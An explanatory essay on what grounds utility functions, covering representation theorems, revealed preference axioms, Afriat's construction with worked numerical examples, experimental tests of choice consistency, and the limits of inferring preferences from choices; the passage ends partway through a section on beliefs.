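# What grounds a utility function, and what it can wrongly attribute to a person

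## What is a utility function, and what is it supposed to describe?

A utility function assigns numbers to alternatives so that a preferred alternative gets a higher number. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy, game theorists use them to model how players respond to one another, and philosophers use them to describe what rational preferences look like. Scholars have disagreed for more than a century about what the numbers measure, if anything. Proposals range from amounts of pleasure to mere regularities in behaviour.

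### Ranking alternatives

An alternative is anything an agent can prefer or choose, such as a good, an outcome or a gamble. The agent is usually a person, but can be anything able to deliberate and act. Economists use "choosing" to mean the act of taking one of the available alternatives. Preferring one alternative to another means ranking it higher, and people rank many things they will never get to choose between. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman's example is someone who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. Whether a preference is a choice, a state of mind or a disposition is contested, and the definitions that follow leave the question open.

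Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Numbers can represent her preferences only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two alternatives, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as milk, then she ranks tea at least as high as milk. Hausman pictures an agent who writes the alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Completeness gives every alternative a row, and transitivity ensures that no alternative belongs on more than one. Any way of numbering the rows that gives higher rows higher numbers is a utility function. If the list of alternatives is finite, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee that such a function exists.

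If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, then tea 3, coffee 2, milk 1 is a utility function for her. Tea 100, coffee 7, milk 0 is another, and it describes her preferences equally well. Both are ordinal utility functions, which means their numbers represent only the order of her preferences. We therefore can't infer from the second set that she likes tea far more than coffee, or that milk is worth nothing to her.

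A well-known argument for transitivity, apart from its mathematical convenience, is that people who violate it can lose money. Suppose Ana preferred tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. If she started with milk, she would pay a small fee to trade it for coffee, another to trade the coffee for tea, and a third to trade the tea for milk. She would then have the milk she began with and less money.

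Hausman takes seriously the problem that Ana's cycle disappears if "tea when the alternative is coffee" and "tea when the alternative is milk" count as different alternatives. She then has an ordinary ranking of four things. Redescribing alternatives in this way would remove any cycle. To prevent that, someone has to decide which differences between alternatives can justify a preference, and that takes a substantive view about what it is rational to care about. Whether a utility function fits a person therefore depends partly on how the modeller describes the alternatives.

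### Acts, states and outcomes

Most choices have uncertain results. The standard way to model them separates acts (what the agent can do), states (features of the world she does not control) and outcomes (what happens to her, given an act and a state). *Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) gives the example of someone with an appointment who can walk or take a bus. The numbers in brackets are Bradley's illustrative utilities.

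| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the bus | Arrive late, pay for a ticket (−2) | Arrive early, pay for a ticket (1) |
| Walk | Arrive a little late, no ticket (−1) | Arrive a little late, no ticket (−1) |

The traveller also has degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1 for how confident she is that each state is the actual one. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

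EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

If she thinks there is a 50% chance of heavy traffic, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Walking has a utility of −1, so she should take the bus. If her degree of belief in heavy traffic is p, the bus has an expected utility of 1 − 3p. When p is more than two-thirds, this is below −1 and she should walk, even though her tastes haven't changed.

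Ordinal numbers cannot do this job. Offer Ana a cup of coffee for certain, or a coin toss that yields tea on heads and milk on tails, and compare three numberings that all represent her ranking:

| Tea | Coffee | Milk | Expected utility of the toss | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Tie |
| 100 | 7 | 0 | 50 | Toss |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1 | 2 | Coffee |

Under ordinalism, the view that utility carries information only about order, the recommendation depends entirely on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats this as a serious threat to the idea of maximising expected utility. Expected utility is an average, and that average is meaningless if there is no fact about how far coffee stands above milk.

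### What the representation theorems deliver

The solution was to ask about gambles directly. Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. In Ana's case, we look for the lottery between her best drink, tea, and her worst, milk, that she finds exactly as good as coffee. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of tea and a 1/4 chance of milk, and we set the utility of milk at 0 and tea at 1, then the utility of coffee must be 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

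The choice of 0 for milk and 1 for tea was arbitrary. Assigning 1 to milk and 5 to tea instead puts coffee at 4, since every new number is four times the old one plus one. Once the numbers for milk and tea are chosen, coffee's number is fixed. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in their zero and their unit. On both of Ana's scales, the step from milk to coffee is three times the step from coffee to tea. But the ratio of tea to coffee is 1.33 on one scale and 1.25 on the other, so it is meaningless to say that tea has so many times the utility of coffee.

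All this assumes that Ana values a lottery at its expected utility. Why should she? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by a utility function. They considered an agent who ranks lotteries with known chances, and they required the following:

- Her ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive.
- It is continuous: if she ranks coffee between tea and milk, some lottery over tea and milk is exactly as good to her as coffee.
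- It satisfies independence: if she ranks tea at least as high as coffee, she also ranks "tea with probability p, otherwise X" at least as high as "coffee with probability p, otherwise X", whatever X and p may be.
- She treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the one-step lottery with the same final chances.

They proved that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that she ranks one lottery above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Any two such functions for the same agent differ only in their zero point and unit, so if u represents her preferences, every other function that represents them has the form a·u + b, with a positive.

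The theorem applies only to people whose preferences satisfy its axioms. One axiom, continuity, implies that someone who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture, will accept some gamble between the $100 and the torture in place of the sure $10. Many people balk at that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a tiny chance of death for a modest reward.

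In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published a counterexample to independence that is harder to dismiss. In the encyclopedia's version, somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2's payout is certain, and also prefer L3 to L4, because both are gambles and L3 has the bigger prize. No utility function over these sums of money can describe such people as maximising expected utility, because preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34·u($2400) to exceed 0.33·u($2500) + 0.01·u($0), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse. Yet it is far from obvious that they are making a mistake.

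Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probability of each outcome. Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in 1954. His agent ranks acts, where an act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Buchak repeats Savage's example in *Decision Theory*, in which a cook is deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. Breaking it yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten.

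Savage inferred beliefs from preferences between bets. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. For this inference to work in general, her preferences must meet several conditions besides completeness and transitivity. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect how she ranks the acts. How she ranks outcomes must not depend on which state is actual, and which event she prefers to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. She must prefer some outcomes to others. Finally, the states must divide finely enough that changing an act's outcome in a small enough event never reverses a strict preference.

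Given all this, Savage proved that there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique except for zero and unit, such that she ranks acts by expected utility. That is a lot to extract from a ranking. (Whether the two functions are the beliefs and desires she actually has is a further matter, as the encyclopedia's notes acknowledge.)

Savage's theorem assigns the agent a single set of beliefs, but this uniqueness depends a good deal on requiring her to rank acts that nobody could perform. She must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids such absurdities by having the agent rank only propositions she considers possible. But in his theory, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions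 is more likely.

None of these theorems provides a common scale for comparing two people's utilities. Ana and her neighbour might rank every drink and every lottery identically, even though she loves tea and he only finds it the least bad drink.

### From pleasure to preference

The word "utility" used to mean something else. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham used it for the property of an object "whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". Strictly, that is a tendency in things, not an amount of anything in a person. But Bentham also held that pleasure and pain govern everything people do, and he spoke of the sum total of a person's pleasures, so it was easy to move from his definition to thinking of utility as a quantity of pleasure.

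British economists of the 1870s and after, such as William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth, took utility to be an amount of pleasurable feeling. In the standard story, as told in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007), one bundle of goods might give a consumer 20 units of pleasurable feeling and another 25, and the consumer picks the second. Economists had relied on introspection for evidence, but by the early twentieth century it no longer counted as scientific observation.

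The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto showed that the theory of exchange does not need utility to be a measurable quantity, and Hicks and Allen (1934) restated his argument for English readers in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*. One can work out how a person ranks any two collections of goods from their utility function, but one cannot recover the function from the ranking, because any other function that rises whenever the first one rises gives the same ranking. Successive positions on the scale could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and as far as behaviour can show, any such series "would do absolutely as well as any other".

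Hicks and Allen then rebuilt the theory of demand on the ranking alone. The old theory used marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of a good. They replaced it with the amount of one good that would just compensate a consumer for losing a unit of another. This amount is the ratio of the two marginal utilities, and it depends only on the ranking. Squaring the utility function, for example, multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor, which cancels. A consumer facing market prices buys up to the point where this ratio equals the ratio of the prices, so economists could explain demand without knowing how much pleasure anyone felt.

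Ten years later, von Neumann and Morgenstern reintroduced utility numbers with meaningful differences, but based them on a ranking of gambles rather than on pleasure. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome gives the definition now standard in economic theory, that one thing has greater utility for a person than another if and only if the person prefers it. He points out that this need not imply anything about the person's good. A soldier who knowingly accepts a painful death to save her comrades is maximising her utility in this sense.

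The older meaning still causes confusion. Hausman warns against saying that someone chose a banana over an apple because it had more utility, as if utility were something bananas contain. She chose it because she preferred it, and the utility number represents that preference. Schwarz traces the confusion to the founders of utilitarianism, who were drawn to the views that only pleasure matters morally and that only pleasure motivates people, and so had little reason to distinguish two senses of "utility".

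### What could ground the numbers

A number in a model needs some non-numerical fact to make it correct. A pencil is 19 centimetres long because of how it compares with other objects. Likewise, if Ana's utility for coffee is three-quarters of the way from her utility for milk to her utility for tea, something about Ana has to make that correct.

The utility function could describe a quantity in her mind, such as how strongly she desires each drink or how much satisfaction she expects from it. Her preferences would then indicate that quantity, as the height of a mercury column indicates the temperature. The function could also describe her preferences themselves, in which case it summarizes a ranking and there is no further magnitude for it to be right or wrong about. Or it could describe her actions, either what she picks when several drinks are on offer or what she would pick if they were.

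These candidates overlap more than they seem to. Buchak separates whether preferences define utility or merely reveal it from whether utility is psychologically real. Functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by the role it plays, say that preferences at least partly constitute utility but that utility is still psychologically real.

Actions are an attractive basis for a utility function because other people can see them. Schwarz, who is not a behaviourist, still gives them a special role. If someone got out of bed, it makes little sense to insist, without further explanation, that their desire to stay there was stronger than their sense of duty. The economist Paul Samuelson went much further. In 1938 he set out to rebuild the theory of consumer choice from observed choices alone, a programme that became known as revealed preference theory.

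That name now covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The modest claim, which almost nobody denies, is that actions are evidence of preferences. The ambitious claim is that preferences are nothing but actions or dispositions to act. Bradley accepts the modest claim but rejects the ambitious one. He argues that if preferring tea is just being disposed to choose it, then "she prefers tea" can neither explain nor justify her choosing it. Most philosophers agree with him, though some have recently defended the ambitious claim, at least for empirical economics.

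If preferences are choices, they are automatically complete, because a person who has to choose will end up doing something, but if they are judgements, completeness is a substantial demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses whether an agent should be able to compare two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone forced to fund one programme or the other will fund one without necessarily judging it better, but a utility function built from her choice would still rank the two.

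The first question is whether the numbers in a utility function are based on a magnitude in the mind, a ranking, or a record of behaviour. The second is what a function that fits all the data can still get wrong about the agent it describes.

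## How can a utility function be built from choices?

Samuelson's 1938 programme aimed at "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" (quoted in Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). The rankings that Hicks and Allen relied on were no easier to observe than amounts of pleasure. Samuelson proposed to start with what people buy at given prices, impose a consistency condition on those purchases, and see how much of the theory of demand followed.

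### The weak and strong axioms

*Rational Demand* (2016), a chapter of Chambers and Echenique's textbook on revealed preference, describes the usual set-up, in which a single consumer makes a series of purchases. For each purchase, we know the prices and the bundle of goods she bought, but nothing about what she thought or felt. We assume that she spent her whole budget each time.

A buyer is choosing between two goods. When both cost 1, she buys four of each, or the bundle (4,4) at prices (1,1). When the first costs 1 and the second costs 3, she buys five of the first and one of the second, or (5,1) at prices (1,3).

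| Prices | Cost of (4,4) | Cost of (5,1) | She buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1) | 8 | 6 | (4,4) |
| (1,3) | 16 | 8 | (5,1) |

On the first occasion she could have bought (5,1) with money to spare, but she chose (4,4). Economists say that (4,4) is "revealed preferred" to (5,1). Her second purchase is not evidence of the opposite preference, because she had 8 to spend and (4,4) would have cost 16.

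Samuelson's condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone takes one bundle when she could have afforded another, she must never take the other when she could have afforded the first. This buyer satisfies it. Another man takes (4,1) at prices (2,1) and (1,4) at prices (1,2). He spends 9 each time, and each time the bundle he passes over would have cost him only 6. He therefore reveals a preference for each bundle over the other. If he likes having more of the goods, no fixed ranking could produce both purchases. A trader could also drain his money, as one could drain Ana's when her preferences were circular.

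The weak axiom only compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle. Here is a buyer of three goods who satisfies it:

| Prices | Cost of A = (2,1,0) | Cost of B = (0,2,1) | Cost of C = (1,0,2) | She buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2,1,2) | 5 | 4 | 6 | A |
| (2,2,1) | 6 | 5 | 4 | B |
| (1,2,2) | 4 | 6 | 5 | C |

No two rows contradict each other. When she buys B she can't afford A, when she buys C she can't afford B, and when she buys A she can't afford C. But she takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no utility function can reproduce. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out cycles of any length. (The example needs three goods because, with two, the weak axiom already excludes such cycles.)

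The weak and strong axioms also differ in what they imply about demand. Suppose the price of tea rises a little, and we give the buyer just enough extra money to afford her old bundle. The weak axiom implies that she won't buy more tea. If she is maximising a utility function, her responses to price changes are also symmetric: after compensation, a small rise in the price of tea changes her coffee purchases by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes her tea purchases. *The Demand Theory of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Mas-Colell, Sonnenschein and Kihlstrom, 1976) shows that only the strong axiom guarantees this symmetry. Infinitely many patterns of demand satisfy the weak axiom but violate the strong one.

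Samuelson was not bothered at first, writing in 1938 that he "cannot see that it is really an important problem". Beck recounts that once Houthakker had closed the gap, Samuelson declared that he had always wanted a theory with the full empirical implications of ordinal utility. By then the programme had moved away from its original aim of removing utility from economics, and it ended up supplying tools for deriving utility functions from choices.

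### Afriat's construction

Houthakker's result applies to a complete demand function, which specifies what someone would buy at every combination of prices and income. Nobody has such a record for a real person. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function that fits a finite list of purchases.

His method works whenever the list satisfies a condition that economists now call the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from one bundle to another, GARP requires that the first cost at least as much as the second at the prices the buyer faced when choosing the second. This is slightly more lenient than Houthakker's condition, because it lets a buyer be indifferent between two bundles and pick either.

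Label the purchases 1, 2, 3 and so on, with prices p₁, p₂, p₃ and bundles x₁, x₂, x₃. Afriat looked for a utility number uᵢ and a positive multiplier λᵢ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases i and j:

uᵢ ≤ uⱼ + λⱼ · pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The expression pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) is how much more bundle i would have cost than bundle j when the buyer chose j. The multiplier converts this difference from money into utility. If bundle i would have been cheaper, its utility must be lower than bundle j's by at least the converted saving. If it would have been more expensive, its utility may be higher, but by no more than the converted extra cost.

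For the first buyer, purchase 1 is (4,4) at prices (1,1) and purchase 2 is (5,1) at prices (1,3). The two inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁(6 − 8) = u₁ − 2λ₁

u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂(16 − 8) = u₂ + 8λ₂

Try u₁ = 5 and u₂ = 3, with both multipliers equal to 1. The inequalities become 3 ≤ 3 and 5 ≤ 11, and both hold. We can then give a number to any other bundle (a, b) by taking the smaller of two expressions, one for each purchase:

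U(a, b) = min{5 + (a + b − 8), 3 + (a + 3b − 8)} = min{a + b − 3, a + 3b − 5}

This function gives 5 to (4,4) and 3 to (5,1). At prices (1,1), a bundle that costs 8 or less can't score above 5, because a + b − 3 is then at most 5. At prices (1,3), a bundle that costs 8 or less can't score above 3, because the other expression is then at most 3. So on both occasions the buyer chose a bundle with the highest U she could afford. The construction guarantees only that no affordable bundle scores higher than the one she chose, so others may score the same. At prices (1,1), for instance, (5,3) also costs 8 and scores 5.

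The numbers 5 and 3 are one solution among many. With both multipliers at 1, any two numbers work if the first exceeds the second by at least 2 and at most 8. If we can also adjust the multipliers, any positive gap works. For example, we could give the bundles 1000 and 0, with multipliers of 1 and 125.

For the man who bought (4,1) and (1,4), the inequalities have no solution with positive multipliers. They are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

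Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if his inequalities have a solution, and that any solution yields a continuous, increasing, concave utility function under which every purchase was at least as good as anything else the buyer could afford. The theorem assumes that she knew what she was buying and that she wasn't satiated. Without the second assumption, any record would fit someone who is indifferent between everything.

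The fitted function's concavity is the feature most likely to mislead. A concave function has diminishing returns, meaning that if the buyer keeps adding equal amounts of a good, each addition raises the function's value by no more than the last. A concave fit doesn't show that she feels this way about the goods. As Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018) explain in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, if some increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases, a concave one does too. So no finite record of purchases at fixed prices could count against concavity without also counting against utility maximisation altogether. The multipliers, which give the utility of an extra unit of money according to the fitted function, are equally uninformative about her, because we set both to 1 for convenience.

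### A finer scale from gambles

Purchases of this kind show the order of a person's preferences, but many different sets of numbers fit that order. If the person maximises expected utility, their choices between gambles can fix the numbers, apart from the choice of zero and unit, by the method von Neumann and Morgenstern described.

Suppose we want someone's utility for sums of money between 0 and 100, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. We offer her a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of 0 or 100. If the sure sum is 20, she gambles, and if it is 30, she takes the money. We narrow the range and find that she switches at 25, so we treat her as indifferent between 25 and the gamble. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so u(25) = 0.5.

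We can repeat the procedure with the number we just found. An even chance of 25 or 100 has an expected utility of 0.75. If she switches from that gamble to a sure sum at 56, then u(56) = 0.75. If she switches at 6 when the gamble is an even chance of 0 or 25, then u(6) = 0.25. We can now predict an answer we haven't asked for. An even chance of 6 or 56 has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should switch at 25 again. If she switches at 15 instead, she isn't maximising the expectation of any utility function over these sums, and we can't use the numbers we assigned her as a measure.

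The value of 0.5 for 25 depends on her believing that the chances are even. It reflects how she trades money against risk, but it does not show whether 25 would give her half the satisfaction of 100.

### How consistent are real choosers?

All of this applies only to people who choose consistently, so it matters how many do. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested 1,182 adults from a survey panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

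Each person made 25 decisions online. In every round the screen showed a sloping line, and the person picked a position on it to divide points between a blue account and a red one. The slope set how many red points the person gave up for each additional blue one, and it changed at random between rounds. The computer then selected one of the accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, one randomly chosen round determined the payment, at four points to the euro. Participants got no feedback before then, so they couldn't adjust their choices to wins and losses.

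A single slip is enough to violate GARP, so a pass or fail isn't very informative. The researchers used an index of Afriat's that measures how far a person's budgets must shrink for the contradictions to disappear. The man who bought (4,1) and (1,4) spent 9 each time and passed over a bundle costing 6. If we cut both budgets to 6, the bundle he passed over no longer costs less than his budget, and the conflict disappears. His score is therefore 6/9, or about 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent chooser.

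The test also needs a benchmark, because some sets of budgets are so easy that nearly anyone would pass. If income changes but prices don't, for example, the budget lines never cross and no purchase can contradict another. Choi and colleagues therefore simulated 25,000 choosers who picked a point on each line at random.

| | Dutch adults | Random choosers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.881 | 0.659 |
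| Share scoring above 0.925 | More than half | About 5% |
| Share with no violations | 22.8% | 0% |

People are far more consistent than chance, but most still aren't fully consistent. The average participant's budgets would have to shrink by about 12% to remove every violation. A common rule of thumb counts scores above 0.95 as close enough to utility maximisation, and 45.2% of participants reached that. Participants look more consistent on another measure, with the largest set of mutually consistent choices containing, on average, about 22 of a person's 25. In an earlier laboratory version with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average score was 0.954, even though those participants made 50 choices and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves.

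The scores seem to reflect something that matters outside the experiment. People under 35 averaged 0.920 and those aged 65 or over averaged 0.843. Among 517 households, a one standard deviation higher score for the person managing the finances went with about 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and several other characteristics. This is a correlation with a fairly wide margin of error, but it held up when the researchers also controlled for past income and attitudes to risk.

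A high score can also come from silly choices. A participant who always puts everything in the blue account scores a perfect 1, because she acts as if her utility were the number of blue points. But the accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue points are more expensive, she could get more points at the same odds by moving everything to red. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices to the data, with the accounts and prices swapped. Someone who cares only about money and odds should remain consistent across both sets. With the mirrored choices included, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

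They also point out that someone facing a complicated decision may fall back on a simple rule that happens to produce consistent choices, so the ordering we infer from those choices may not be her true one. This limits what the test can establish, because she would get the same score whether she weighed up every option or just split the points evenly each time.

Passing GARP is also less demanding than maximising expected utility, which requires the further conditions that gamble-based scales rely on. A 2025 experiment measured both. It gave 308 people in Britain and Germany menus of two to four lotteries, showed each menu five times, and let them put off choosing at a cost. About a quarter behaved like maximisers of some ordinal utility function throughout, and about a fifth like maximisers of expected utility. Both groups were larger in the last 15 decisions than in the first 15, though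 the problems were identical, so practice seems to help. Nearly half of the participants also revealed indifference between some options. A test that showed each menu once and forced a single choice would probably record that indifference as a strict preference.

### When more data pin the function down

Even perfect consistency leaves a problem. Go back to the buyer who took (4,4) and (5,1), and keep 3 as the number for (5,1) but raise the number for (4,4) from 5 to 9. Afriat's inequalities still hold with both multipliers at 1, and the new function is

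V(a, b) = min{a + b + 1, a + 3b − 5}

U and V fit the buyer's two purchases equally well, but they rank some bundles differently. With 12 to spend at prices (1,2), she will buy (10,1) if U describes her and (6,3) if V does.

A third purchase would help here, but in general more purchases don't always settle the matter. Zadimoghaddam and Roth distinguish rationalising past choices, which requires only a function that fits them, from learning, which requires a function that also predicts new ones. They cite a result by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that if the buyer's utility function could be any increasing function, no method can guarantee useful predictions from any finite number of purchases, whatever process generates the prices. A family of functions that large always contains some that fit the buyer's past purchases but imply different future ones.

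One can learn a utility function from choices only by narrowing the family of possible functions in advance. Zadimoghaddam and Roth begin with linear utility, where each unit of a good adds a fixed amount, and they cap how much of each good the buyer can take. The buyer starts with the good that gives her the most value per unit of money and works down until her budget runs out. If tea costs twice as much as coffee and she takes more tea than coffee, a unit of tea must be worth at least twice as much to her as a unit of coffee. If she takes more coffee than tea at different prices, that puts an upper limit on the same ratio. Their algorithm keeps a running lower and upper limit for every pair of goods. The number of purchases needed to predict her choices reliably grows roughly with the square of the number of goods, which is manageable. They also extend the method to utilities with diminishing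 returns for each good, as long as the goods don't interact and the returns don't change too abruptly.

Those guarantees depend on the assumption that utility is linear or that the value of each good is separate from the others. If the buyer wants tea only when she also has milk, that assumption is false, and the limits the method computes for the value of tea have no meaning.

*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that observing more and more of a person's choices between pairs of uncertain prospects may not reveal their utility function. This is so even if only one function represents their preferences, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Decision theorists usually take a theorem proving such uniqueness as a sign that choices determine utility. But a series of utility functions, each fitting a larger set of choices than the last, can converge on a function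 different from the one that generated the choices.

For example, suppose we divide the correct utility function by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and so on. Every resulting function represents the person's preferences perfectly, but the numbers shrink towards zero for every alternative, so in the limit she appears to be indifferent between everything. Fixing the zero and unit, as we did with u(0) and u(100), prevents this, but the estimated preferences themselves may still fail to approach the real ones.

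Knowing in advance that people prefer more money makes their preferences easier to estimate. Chambers and colleagues consider prospects that pay money in different states of the world, and assume that a person prefers one prospect to another if it pays more in every state. Each choice then implies her preferences in many comparisons she wasn't asked to make. If she prefers prospect A to prospect B, she must also prefer anything that pays more than A in every state to anything that pays less than B in every state. With enough well-spread choices, these implications keep the estimate close to her actual preferences. The method then recovers both the beliefs and the utilities of people who maximise expected utility given their own degrees of belief. It works even if people make mistakes, provided that they pick the option they prefer more often than the other one by a definite margin.

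This is a strong positive result, but it depends on a substantial assumption. Choices reveal a person's beliefs and utilities only if she has beliefs and utilities of the kind the model describes. The same preferences will usually have other representations, with different components. An economist who wants to know how averse somebody is to risk, or how heavily she discounts the future, has to pick a type of utility function in which that quantity is a parameter. More data will make the estimate of the parameter more precise, but the economist still has to choose the type.

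Fitting a utility function to a buyer's purchases also cannot show whether she was trying to solve a computationally hard problem. Zadimoghaddam and Roth report a finding by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman that whenever some utility function fits a set of purchases, a function that is computationally easy to maximise fits them as well. So even if the buyer's real problem were too hard for any computer to solve efficiently, her purchases would still fit a function that is easy to maximise.

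### Why utility comes last

The first buyer took (4,4) when she could have had (5,1). We recorded that as a revealed preference, turned the preference into an inequality, and then found numbers that satisfied it: 5 for (4,4) and 3 for (5,1). These utilities can't explain why she took (4,4), since we gave it the larger number because she took it.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against this mistake long before Hausman, in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls it the "causal utility fallacy" and gives it a section in *Rational Decisions* (2008). Elsewhere, in a passage quoted by Lehtinen (2011) in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Binmore discusses Adam, who would choose one outcome when another is available. Binmore says it is "nonsense to say that Adam chooses the former because its utility is greater". The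 theorist assigned that outcome a greater utility after learning what Adam would choose.

A runner's place on a list of race results doesn't cause her to finish ahead of her rivals. Something else does, such as being faster, and the list is no evidence against such a cause. The causal utility fallacy similarly mistakes the utility number for a cause of the choice. Someone who avoids the fallacy can still think that choices have mental causes, and even that preferences are among them.

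Lehtinen agrees that utility numbers give nobody a reason to choose, but thinks the sentence "She chose it because its utility was higher" can be harmless. It may just be shorthand for saying that she preferred it, and that we already assume she chooses what she prefers. This seems right if we have grounds besides the choice itself for attributing the preference to her. If the choice is our only evidence for the preference, the full version is no more informative than the shorthand. And if the preference is nothing more than the choice, the explanation is completely circular.

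Prediction is different because it uses one set of choices to forecast another. In a passage Beck quotes, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe the usual method. The economist picks a family of utility functions, estimates which member best fits the observed choices, and uses it to predict what the person would choose from options she hasn't yet faced. This works only if something about the person stays the same from one set of choices to the next, but the method doesn't show what that is.

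Some economists need nothing more than that. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made the best-known case for this attitude in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which first circulated in the mid-2000s. They were responding to neuroeconomics, which uses brain measurements to study choice, and they disputed two of its claims. One is that physiological and psychological evidence can count for or against economic models. The other is that economists should judge people's welfare by the "true utility" that makes them happy, not by the "choice utility" that accounts for what they do.

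Gul and Pesendorfer's argument against the first claim is roughly that a utility function in an economic model describes how someone chooses under various constraints, so the model assumes nothing about what happens in her brain. A brain scan therefore can't contradict the model's assumptions, and if the model predicts her choices correctly, the scan gives no reason to reject it. A comment on the website Econlib (2006) accepts this logic, using the example that a study of cats could hardly disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it criticizes Gul and Pesendorfer for treating the separation of economics from psychology almost as a matter of definition.

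The complaint has some force. The only psychological premise Afriat's construction needs is that the buyer wants more, and a utility function built that way has no psychological content for a scan to refute. But economists usually also want to predict purchases that aren't in the record. U and V fit the buyer's past purchases equally well but predict different purchases when she has 12 to spend at prices (1,2). Gul and Pesendorfer can reply that another purchase would decide between U and V, which is true if we can wait for one. If we have to predict her behaviour before she has faced anything similar, it could help to ask her whether she likes the two goods in combination. Her answer would be evidence about which function to use, even though it isn't a choice.

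*How mindless is standard economics really?* raises a related objection from within the theory. It argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence besides choices, and has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

The construction provides no evidence either way about whether choice utility measures the buyer's welfare. It gives (4,4) a higher number than (5,1) without any premise about which bundle leaves her better off. Anyone who uses choice utility to measure her welfare has to add that premise and defend it, just as a neuroeconomist has to defend the claim that some brain signal measures her happiness.

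## Can preferences be inferred from actions without knowing what the agent believes?

Afriat's construction assumes that the buyer knew what she was buying. Samuelson's original theory made the same assumption, which let him match preferences to behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Guala (2019) argues in *Preferences* that this match fails once people can be mistaken or unsure about what is on offer.

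### The argument from belief

In Guala's example, Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and thinks both are open, so he goes there too.

Suppose Tony wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed. He and Vincent have both gone to Bella Napoli when they could have gone to Vesuvio. If we infer preferences from the act alone, we have to say that both men prefer Bella Napoli. We will then correctly predict that Vincent will go back next week, when everyone knows Vesuvio is open, but wrongly predict that Tony will too.

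Beck repeats a similar case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. If we inferred her preference from the act alone, we would conclude that she prefers eating wasabi to leaving it, and we would wrongly expect her to eat it again when the jar has a label. We would also miss that she likes avocado.

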